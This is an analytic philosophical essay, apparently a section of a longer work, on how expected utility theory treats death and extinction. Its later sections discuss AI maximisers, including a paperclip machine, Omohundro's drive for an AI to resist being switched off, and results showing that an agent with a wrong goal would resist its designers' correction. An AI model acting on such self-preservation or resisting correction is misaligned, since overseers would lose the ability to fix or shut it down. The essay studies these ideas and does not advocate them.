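She prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. This violates independence, because the same thing was added to both. The rule goes wrong because she rarely survives A, so the added 0 accounts for most of the cases in which she survives the mixture containing A, but only half of those in which she survives the mixture containing B.

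Her preferences also make it hard for her to stick to a plan. Suppose we toss a coin, and she gets a sure 0 if it lands heads and a choice between A and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, planning to choose B scores 0.3 and planning to choose A scores 0.09, so she wants to choose B. But if the coin lands tails, she will choose A. Foreseeing this, she would gladly accept 0.5 on tails instead of the choice, since that scores 0.25 rather than 0.09. She would be giving up 0.1 to avoid her later choice, when she could have had 0.6 by choosing B.

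Certain death has no score under her rule because the calculation divides zero by zero, as it does for the average welfare of an empty population. Giving death a place in her ranking doesn't fix this. The rule gives any outcome X the same score as a half-and-half mixture of X and death, so she must be indifferent between X and the mixture. But if she preferred X to death, independence would require her to prefer X to the mixture, and if she preferred death to X, it would require her to prefer the mixture to X. Either preference would contradict that indifference, so by completeness she must be indifferent between X and death. Since X can be any outcome, she must be indifferent between death and flourishing and between death and misery, and therefore, by transitivity, between flourishing and misery. So only people who don't care what happens if they survive can follow this rule coherently.

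Choosing A can be coherent if the agent gives death a high enough utility; the mistake is to leave death out of the utility function. If death has utility *d*, A is worth 0.1 + 0.9*d*, which is more than 0.6 whenever *d* is above about 0.56. Someone who gave her own death a utility of 0.9, as Paul gave extinction, would choose A and would also prefer the mixture containing it.

A similar choice arises in the theory of artificial agents. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from its surroundings and maximises reward, so that it can pursue other goals. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. We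 then have to assign utilities to histories that end, and we need not follow the usual practice for reward-maximisers of counting death as zero further reward. Once we have assigned these utilities, von Neumann-Morgenstern theory applies to the agent again.

Another method ignores the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and reweights the rest so that their predicted probabilities add up to 1. This resembles evaluating a gamble conditional on survival, but its purpose is to correct a faulty predictor, not to treat death as irrelevant.

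Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and judging each history by its worst possible continuation. If we treated extinction this way and misery were the worst continuation, extinction would score 0, the same as misery. This can't represent Nadia's preferences, because she gives extinction 0.3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this pessimistic method gives the same values as the standard theory of reward in many cases, but they note that it can't reproduce every way of assigning utilities to histories that end in death.

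### Declining to rank extinction

Someone may say that extinction has "no value" because she has no preference between it and other outcomes. This violates completeness. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a theory for such agents. Aumann doubted that rationality requires people to compare everything, since some choices are too complicated to judge and others involve situations that nobody will ever face. Extinction seems a good example of both. He also thought that people could make rough comparisons without an exact break-even point. For instance, someone might prefer cocoa to a gamble that will probably give her coffee and otherwise tea, and prefer the gamble if tea were more likely, but be unwilling to say at what probability her preference changes.

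In this theory an agent still has a utility function, and if she prefers X to Y then X has the higher expected utility. But X can have the higher expected utility without her preferring it, and functions that differ by more than their zero point and unit can represent her preferences equally well. Two years later Aumann (1964) corrected one of his theorems, which was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, or if we strengthen the assumption that corresponds to continuity.

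A gap in someone's preferences is different from indifference, just as two things being incomparable is different from their being equally good. In Thornley's example, you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg.

Suppose Olga compares extinction with gambles that lead to either flourishing or misery. She has no preference when the chance of flourishing is between 20% and 60%, so raising it from 30% to 31% doesn't give her one. If misery has utility 0 and flourishing has utility 1, we can represent her by a range of utilities for extinction, from 0.2 to 0.6. She then prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility for every number in the range. She still prefers extinction to a gamble with a 10% chance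 of flourishing, so she can rank extinction against some gambles even though it has no single utility for her.

An agent could refuse more thoroughly to rank extinction by giving it a range of utilities from −5 to 5, which leaves it unranked against flourishing, misery and every gamble between them. A 99% chance of flourishing with a 1% chance of extinction then has an expected utility between 0.94 and 1.04. She prefers this gamble to misery, but has no preference between it and certain flourishing. She therefore has no preference for removing the risk of extinction, even if she had to give up nothing to do so. If she would remove it, she ranks extinction below flourishing, even if she says that extinction has no value.

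### Do money pumps rule out gaps?

The theorem gives no reason to have complete preferences. Thornley stresses this against writers on AI safety who claim that advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility because they would otherwise pursue *dominated* strategies. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The theorem shows what follows from the axioms, but we need further arguments to show that an agent should or will satisfy them.

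The best-known arguments use *money pumps*, which are series of trades in which people pay for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson begins with a professor who prefers contract A (a full professorship at $5,000) to B (an associate professorship at $5,500), B to C (an assistant professorship at $6,000), and C to A. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

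A professor who foresaw this could stop after the first swap. But suppose the dean first offers to let him keep A for good in return for a small fee. If he declines, the dean will offer B, and if he declines that too, the dean will offer C in place of A. The professor knows that he would take C at the last step, so he would take B at the second. If he declines the first offer, then, he will end up with B. Since he prefers A to B even after paying the fee, he pays to keep a contract he already had.

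The money-pump argument for the completeness axiom has a weakness. Suppose Olga holds a gamble with a 40% chance of flourishing. We offer to swap it for extinction, and then to swap extinction for the same gamble with a small loss attached. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and end up with a worse version of what she had. But she may also decline one of them, so her preferences don't force her to take the loss.

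Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the original gamble, she won't accept the worse version. He argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices, this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference.

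Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options that are no longer available. If so, the fact that Olga turned down the original gamble shouldn't affect whether she accepts the worse version. He also argues that people who escape money pumps by sticking to a plan face other problems. Another of his pumps is meant to force a loss, but it relies on a principle of precaution. Roughly, Olga should avoid a situation where she could make herself worse off if she has nothing to gain by entering it. Critics reply that she has nothing to fear from such a situation if the later choice is entirely up to her.

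Thornley's argument seems stronger. Olga uses the past only to settle choices that her preferences leave open, which looks like ordinary prudence. But incomplete preferences may cause other problems. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with such preferences will violate transitivity if it forbids them to prefer one option to another that never does worse. If that is right, these agents face a more serious money pump than the one for completeness, and Thornley's defence, which assumes transitivity, would need another basis.

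Extinction is also awkward to trade. Gustafsson acknowledges that his arguments assume outcomes can occur in the order the pump requires. Once extinction has happened, nobody is left to swap it for anything, so Olga would have to trade plans instead, such as the settings of a machine that will act next year.

### Whether utility measures how good an outcome is

Nadia's utility of 0.3 for extinction comes from her preferences, which might be mistaken or wicked, so it doesn't show that extinction is 30% of the way from misery to flourishing in goodness. Someone who wanted humanity dead out of spite could give extinction a utility of 1 and still satisfy all four axioms.

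Even if Nadia always prefers the better of two gambles, her utilities may not measure *how much* better one outcome is than another. Paul might think extinction is halfway between misery and flourishing, but be so unwilling to gamble with humanity's future that he would choose a gamble between the two over certain extinction only if it gave at least a 90% chance of flourishing. He would then have the same preferences as someone who thought extinction nearly as good as flourishing.

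Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, when John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to defend utilitarianism. Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem, as Greaves sets it out, rests on three assumptions. The first is that the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms. The second is that the ranking by how good they are for each person does too. The third is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that we can represent overall goodness as the sum of everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. In a second theorem, Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer would prefer given an equal chance of being each member of society.

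Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians want to add up well-being, which von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may not measure. Suppose Ada's well-being could be 0, 25 or 100, and that 25 for certain is as good for her as an even chance of 0 or 100. Her utilities could then be 0, 5 and 10, because the middle outcome has to be halfway between the others. Suppose the same is true of Bert. Their utilities add up to 10 if both have a well-being of 25, and also if Ada has 100 and Bert has 0, so Harsanyi's sum makes the two outcomes equally good. But total well-being is 50 in the first outcome and 100 in the second, so a utilitarian would prefer the second.

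Weymark examined the dispute in detail in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Fleurbaey and Mongin note in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016) that Sen's critique became better known after this survey. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse it without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

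One reply is that the objection presupposes a scale we don't have. In Ada's case, we assumed that the middle outcome was worth 25. Greaves quotes Broome, who doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to whether it is better. If we lack that idea, preferences between gambles might help to supply it. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, agreed that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think their proposal was enough to answer the objection.

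Greaves turns this kind of reply into a claim about language. She suggests that before decision theory, talk about amounts of well-being was indeterminate, much as "twice as big" is when applied to a cubic package. We can't say whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide until we know whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. On this view, Harsanyi did nothing wrong by choosing one of the permissible meanings, and Sen's demand for proof that utility really measures well-being has no definite content.

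Greaves considers other ways to fix the scale. If happiness comes in small steps, we could count the steps between two states. But there might be far more steps between two high levels of happiness than between two low ones, even when people would ordinarily judge the differences to be about equal. A scale based on gambles at least reflects how much is at stake in moving from one outcome to another. Sen thought that introspection could supply the numbers instead. Greaves answers that introspection can't give a word a meaning it doesn't already have.

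Her argument is about individual well-being, but we can extend it to whole outcomes. We would then deny any difference between a Paul who thinks extinction is nearly as good as flourishing and a Paul who thinks it is only halfway there but is very cautious. Giving extinction a utility of 0.9 would just mean counting it as 90% of the way to flourishing. That is hard to accept for anyone who has been reluctant to gamble with something they didn't think especially valuable. But the indeterminacy is probably worse for extinction than for well-being. Everybody agrees that $100 helps a poor person more than a rich one, and any scale of well-being has to respect judgements like that. We agree on few such judgements about how extinction compares with other futures.

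Harsanyi's theorems assume a fixed population, so even if he was right about utility, we can't use them to work out how bad extinction is. Extinction changes who will ever live, so we would first need a way to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

### What coherence settles about extinction

Suppose the government has to choose between two policies. The first gives a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction, and the second gives a 92% chance of flourishing and an 8% chance of misery. With flourishing at 1 and misery at 0, the expected utilities are:

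| Agent | Utility of extinction | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Nadia | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Tom | −0.21 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Paul and Nadia should choose the first policy and Tom the second, and the axioms give none of them a reason to change their mind. But if Nadia chose the second policy, this would conflict with her earlier indifference between extinction and a 30% chance of flourishing. She would have to revise one of these judgements or reject an axiom, and the axioms don't determine which she should do.

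She might object that extinction caused by a reckless government is a different outcome from the extinction she considered before. This is sometimes reasonable, since people may care how humanity ends. But Gustafsson points out that if we could distinguish outcomes however we liked, we could make any pattern of choices look consistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. To apply that test, we need a view about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't provide.

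Paul, Nadia and Tom each assign a utility to an outcome in which they would all be dead, and the theory allows this. Someone who insists that only people alive in an outcome can make it bad may answer that these are merely preferences held before the extinction. That reply is coherent, but she still has to rank extinction to have complete preferences, and we have seen what happens if she leaves it out of her gambles.

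We also can't tell from the utilities whether extinction is bad in itself or only worse than something else. We could set extinction's utility at 0, 50 or −1,000 for any of the three and, if we shifted the other utilities by the same amount, no preference would change. The theory can represent Tom's judgement that extinction would be worse than survival in misery, but if he also thinks an empty world would be bad even with nothing to compare it to, no choice between gambles could reveal that.

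## Whether a maximiser must survive to realise what it values

Tom can rank a future in which he is dead, but once he is dead he can't do anything to bring it about. If valuing something involves trying to achieve it, perhaps an agent has to stay alive to get what it values, and nothing that happens after it dies can count as success. That would bring back the need for a living evaluator. We can test this on a *maximiser*, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility by its own utility function.

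### A million paperclips

Suppose a machine's utility is the total number of paperclips ever made. It can keep running and make 1,000 clips, or it can feed its own parts into an automatic factory that will then make a million. It will choose the factory, even though this destroys it, because the factory will make more clips. It would do the same if the factory might fail, as long as the chance of success was above 0.1%.

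A second machine gets a reward of 1 for each clip that passes its camera, and its utility is the total reward it receives.

| Machine | Live and make 1,000 clips | Die and leave 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts clips in the world | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Counts clips it sees | 1,000 | 0 |

The first machine has a *world-directed* utility function, which depends on how the world goes. The second has a *reward-directed* one, which depends on the machine's own future experiences or rewards. Both machines can satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

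Some people think that every agent must be like the second machine. De Blanc sets out their argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. An agent's decisions depend only on what is in its mind, so it can compare only the experiences it expects to have. A woman who says she would die to save other people must therefore expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

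De Blanc doubts that a brain could produce a lifetime's satisfaction in a few moments. He also thinks the argument confuses the mind evaluating now with the minds it predicts. To evaluate a plan, the woman predicts how it could turn out, scores each outcome and averages the scores, weighted by probability. She does this in her own mind today, but the scores can depend on anything in the predicted futures, such as how many people have ice cream. They need not depend on the state of her own mind in those futures, and in some of them she is dead.

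A commenter replied that agents know the world only through their senses, so any utility function they can calculate is a function of sense data. Sense data are an agent's only evidence, but its utility function can also depend on things it never senses. Suppose the factory either works or jams just after destroying the machine. The machine's sense data are the same in both cases, so a function of its sense data over its whole life scores them equally. A function that counts clips gives a million if the factory works and zero if it jams. A machine with that function therefore has a reason to check the factory for faults before feeding itself in.

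### Why most goals make survival useful

The first machine would usually be careful about its safety, even if it would die for clips. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he illustrated one of them with a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so it will try to stop them even if nobody has programmed it to fear death.

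*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why an agent can have a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. If its goal extends into the future, it can often make success more likely by being there to work on it. Bostrom thought the word "drive" could mislead people, since most people have good reasons to file a tax return but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

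We can write the value of survival as a means to the agent's goal as

S = EU(the agent survives) − EU(the agent dies)

where EU is expected utility. When the clip machine has no factory and nobody else makes clips, S is 1,000 − 0 = 1,000, so it protects itself. When it has the factory, S is 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000, and it gives itself up. Its goal is the same in both cases. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. If sacrificing itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, a robot with no survival instinct might do so more readily than a human would. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes another exception, in which a weaker AI destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can prevail.

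Such cases may be rare, because an agent can seldom be sure that anyone else will do the work. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a system can guard against its own loss by copying itself or building other agents to pursue its goals. But it will usually still want to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to those goals than of the other agents' commitment. For example, if a successor could make 1,200 clips but had a 25% chance of making something else instead, it would make 900 on average, so a machine that could make 1,000 itself should stay alive. Bostrom concluded that for software that can easily copy itself or change bodies, preserving its goals matters more than preserving any particular machine.

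A world-directed goal can also refer to the agent. If the chess robot's utility function counts only games that *it* wins, another robot's victories are worth nothing to it. Its wins are events in the world, but none of them can happen after it is destroyed. Similarly, an author's wish for a book to be finished can be fulfilled without her, unless she wants to finish it herself.

### Death as missing probability

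A reward-directed agent's rewards stop when it dies, so whether it acts to stay alive depends on whether those rewards are positive or negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for idealised agents related to AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

In their model, the agent acts, the environment sends back a *percept* (an observation and a reward), and the agent acts again. If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again, because its policy only tells it how to respond to histories that end in a percept. Martin and colleagues count this as death. The probability of death is whatever is missing from the probabilities of the possible percepts:

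L(h, a) = 1 − Σ μ(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the agent's action, and μ(e | h, a) is the probability that the environment returns percept e. The sum is over all possible percepts. For example, if a machine presses a button and has a 50% chance of seeing a red light, a 30% chance of seeing a green one and no chance of perceiving anything else, the remaining 20% is its chance of dying.

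We could instead add an extra percept that means "dead", give it the missing 20%, and have it repeat for ever with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value under both descriptions. A policy's value is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability and by a discount for delay, so the extra percept adds only zeros. The agent therefore behaves as if death were an endless series of zero rewards, even if nothing in its program represents death.

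Two further theorems concern an agent that knows the true probabilities. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. If no reward is ever negative, the agent won't choose certain death when some available action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, every action that might let it live has a negative value, so it will choose certain death whenever it can. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome for the agent to the best.

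This is surprising because moving the zero point of a utility function normally changes no preferences. But that rule applies to the utilities of whole histories. Adding 1 to the reward at each step adds 5 to a five-step life and 50 to a fifty-step life (ignoring discounting), so it favours longer lives. Similarly, when we subtracted 3 from the welfare of every life in futures F and G, G fell below the empty outcome, which had no lives to subtract from.

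The 0 for death comes from adding up rewards and stopping when there are no more, just as Ruth's 0 for extinction came from adding up the welfare of nobody. The theorems therefore don't show that death is really worth 0. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that engineers could make use of this 0 by giving an AI negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

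### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe a small "perilous" environment in which we can calculate the effect exactly. At each step the agent chooses a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its size, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on.

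An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second and a 1/8 chance of receiving the third. Its score is therefore

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

So the safe policy is better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe one becomes −2 and the risky one becomes −1. The safe policy then scores −2, while the risky policy scores −1 × 1/3 = −1/3 and is now better. To restore the original order, we have to subtract 3 from the rewards at the steps after death as well.

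| Safe and risky rewards | Reward per step after death | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

The weights on the steps add to 1. On average, the risky agent is alive for steps with a total weight of 1/3 and dead for the other 2/3. In the second row, subtracting 3 therefore lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 but that of the risky policy by only 1. In the third row, it lowers both values by 3, so the safe policy is again better by 1/3.

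A much smaller change can also reverse the order. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards and leave death at 0, the rewards become 0.4 and 1.4. The safe policy then scores 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47. Both rewards are positive, so this agent would refuse certain death, as the theorem about self-preservation requires, but it will take a 50% risk of death at every step, which the theorem does not rule out.

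An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has a further problem, because it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at each step. If it survives ten steps, the chance that they are dangerous falls to about 26%, and after twenty steps to about 11%. This reasoning is sound, but the agent can never observe the one event that would prove the danger. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it is following tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

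### Scoring a history that ends

Wyeth and Hutter's general theory requires us to assign utilities to histories that end. Giving death −3 was one way to do this, but we could also give a short history a high score because of how it ended.

This lets us describe the first paperclip machine, but a history in this framework is only the sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, and doesn't include what happens in the world after the last percept. Whether the factory then works or jams, the machine has the same history, so a utility function over histories must assign both outcomes the same utility. The best we can do is score the history by what we should expect to follow from it. If the machine's last percept was a report that the factory had a 90% chance of working, we could give that history a utility of 900,000.

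That number combines a value (the number of clips) with a belief (that the factory will probably work). It can still lead to the right choice, but the machine doesn't value the report. We avoid this problem if we assign utilities to outcomes, which include the clips themselves. Someone who considered only the agent's own history might wrongly infer that nothing after its death could matter to it.

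Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be *continuous*, which roughly means that what happens very late can't make a large difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can claim a reward once, and receives 1 − 1/t if it claims at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. Someone who wants humanity to survive but doesn't mind when it achieves things could face the same problem.

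### Which utility function judges the future

An agent's utility function may change before the agent dies, and we then need to know whether to evaluate its later years by the old function or the new one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. In the paper's example, a machine built to win at chess discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can change its utility function to one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

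They compare three ways of evaluating this change. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but doesn't account for the fact that changing itself will change its behaviour. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and predicts its future behaviour correctly.

Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so that a steady score of 1 per step adds up to 10. The machine would score 0.6 per step on its present function if it kept playing properly, but only 0.1 if it changed its goal, because it would then play carelessly.

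| Agent | Predicted score if it keeps its goal | Predicted score if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the ignorant agent might make it by accident, and the realistic agent doesn't make it. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a similar proof, but it assumes that the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly improves its prospects. Everitt and colleagues don't need that assumption to show that realistic agents keep pursuing their original goals, although these agents may make harmless changes, such as rewriting their code to run faster.

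The agents in this model never die, but we can extend the comparison to agents that do. A hedonistic agent has no utility function after it dies, so the years after its death have no score unless we stipulate one. We met the same problem with V(r(w), w), which takes its standard from whoever is alive at the time. A realistic agent applies its present utility function to the whole future, so it can judge a future in which it no longer exists, just as it can judge one in which it has come to prefer losing at chess.

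The hedonistic agent may be the one that needs to survive. Everitt and colleagues warn that once it gives itself a perfect score whatever happens, its only remaining goal may be to survive so that it keeps receiving that score. They leave open whether it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

A maximiser that judges by its present function may still choose to change that function. Omohundro suggests that a defeated military system would rather have its goals altered than be destroyed, if the alteration kept some of the original ones. Suppose an enemy will scrap our clip machine unless it agrees to spend half its time making staples, which it will then come to value too. If agreeing lets it make 500 clips instead of none, it should agree, because it judges the bargain only by the clips it values now.

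The present function may also be a bad one. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. Their results establish which standard a consistent agent will use, but not whether anyone else should share it.

### Wills and unfinished work

People also have desires that don't depend on their being alive. A woman may want her daughter to finish school whether or not she lives to see it, but want a comfortable chair next winter only if she is there to sit in it. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *categorical*. It can give her a reason to go on living, because she can help with the fees and the homework. The desire for the chair gives her no such reason, since she won't need one if she dies. But a categorical desire can also give her a reason to die, for example if her daughter needs the last place in a lifeboat.

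Bequests are a more ordinary case. A retired sailor with no family could spend his £50,000 on cruises, but he leaves it to a lifeboat station for a new engine. Perhaps he does so for the pleasure he gets now from the thought of being generous. One commenter on de Blanc's post made a similar suggestion about people who say they would die for others.

Another commenter offered a good test, in which your friend is dying and you can choose between two pills. The first will cure him but convince you for the rest of your life that he died. The second will let him die but convince you that he is well and living far away, and you will have pleasant imaginary conversations with him. The commenter expected people to choose the first. The sailor could have a similar choice between making a valid will and then forgetting it, or making an invalid one and dying believing that it is valid. If he chooses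 the valid will, he wants the station to get its engine, and the pleasant feeling comes from wanting that.

Someone else might care about nothing after his own death. He would accept £100 today in return for a flood in his town the day after he dies. Bostrom discusses a comparable character, invented by Parfit, who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says that such a person could be extremely good at planning. The man who doesn't mind the flood could be too. He might argue that death is a less arbitrary boundary than Tuesday, since all his experiences stop there. That is a good reason not to plan for his own comfort after death, but it doesn't explain why he should stop caring about his neighbours, whose experiences continue.

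If the engine saves a crew two years after the sailor's death, it is less clear whether this is good *for him*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* discusses the corresponding claim about harm, the *posthumous harm thesis*, which says that events after a person's death can still harm her. One difficulty is saying when the harm or benefit occurs. When the engine saves the crew, there is no sailor to benefit, but if he benefits when he signs the will, a later event seems to have affected an earlier time. A defender can answer that the rescue doesn't change his past, but does make it true that he was giving his money to something that would succeed. We already accept that later events can make such descriptions true. For example, if a woman plants an acorn in 1900 and the tree falls on a church in 2020, the fall makes it true that she planted the tree that would fall on the church.

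That answer explains how a posthumous benefit is possible, but not which successes benefit the dead. If getting anything we want is good for us, a man who reads about a lost dog and hopes its owner finds it will benefit when she does, even if he never thinks about the dog again. That is hard to believe. The view also makes self-sacrifice very difficult to describe. If a soldier most wants his comrades to live and dies to save them, he gets what he most wanted, so on this view his death seems to have been good for him.

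We could avoid these results by counting only desires that can't be fulfilled unless the person is alive at the time. The soldier's desire for his comrades' survival then doesn't count, so he does make a sacrifice. But the sailor's desire about the engine doesn't count either, so there are no posthumous benefits. A looser rule would count desires about the person's own projects. It would count the desire of the man in Parfit's example who worked to save Venice, but not that of the man who read about the dog. This rule seems closer to what most people think, though it leaves the soldier's case uncertain, because protecting his comrades may well have been his project.

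### Good by its standard and good for it

The paperclip machine may have no experiences and no welfare, in which case nothing is good or bad for it, but the factory's million clips are still the best available result by its standard. If we gave the machine a capacity for pleasure and pain without changing its utility function, dying might become bad for it, but it would still choose to die. An outcome can therefore be good by an agent's standard without being good *for* that agent.

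An outcome can also be good for someone and still rank low by his own standard. A man who hates himself may rank futures in which he suffers above futures in which he is happy, even though happiness would be good for him. Such rankings are easy to confuse with welfare because people use the word "utility" for both.

So we can say that extinction is bad by Tom's standard without showing that it would harm him after his death. If he dies peacefully in 2060 and humanity dies out in 2200, he may be no worse off than if it had survived, but his ranking covers both futures. It would also be odd for him to defend his concern for later generations by saying that their survival would benefit him.

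Tom can die to prevent extinction because the people who survive can carry on the music and science he cares about. Whether humanity could sacrifice itself in the same way depends on what we want. It might be possible if we cared only about forests or the theory of nature. But if someone wants human beings to flourish, humanity's survival is part of her goal, while her own survival is useful to it only if she can help. Nothing can replace humanity in that goal, just as no other player can replace the chess robot whose utility function counts only its own wins.
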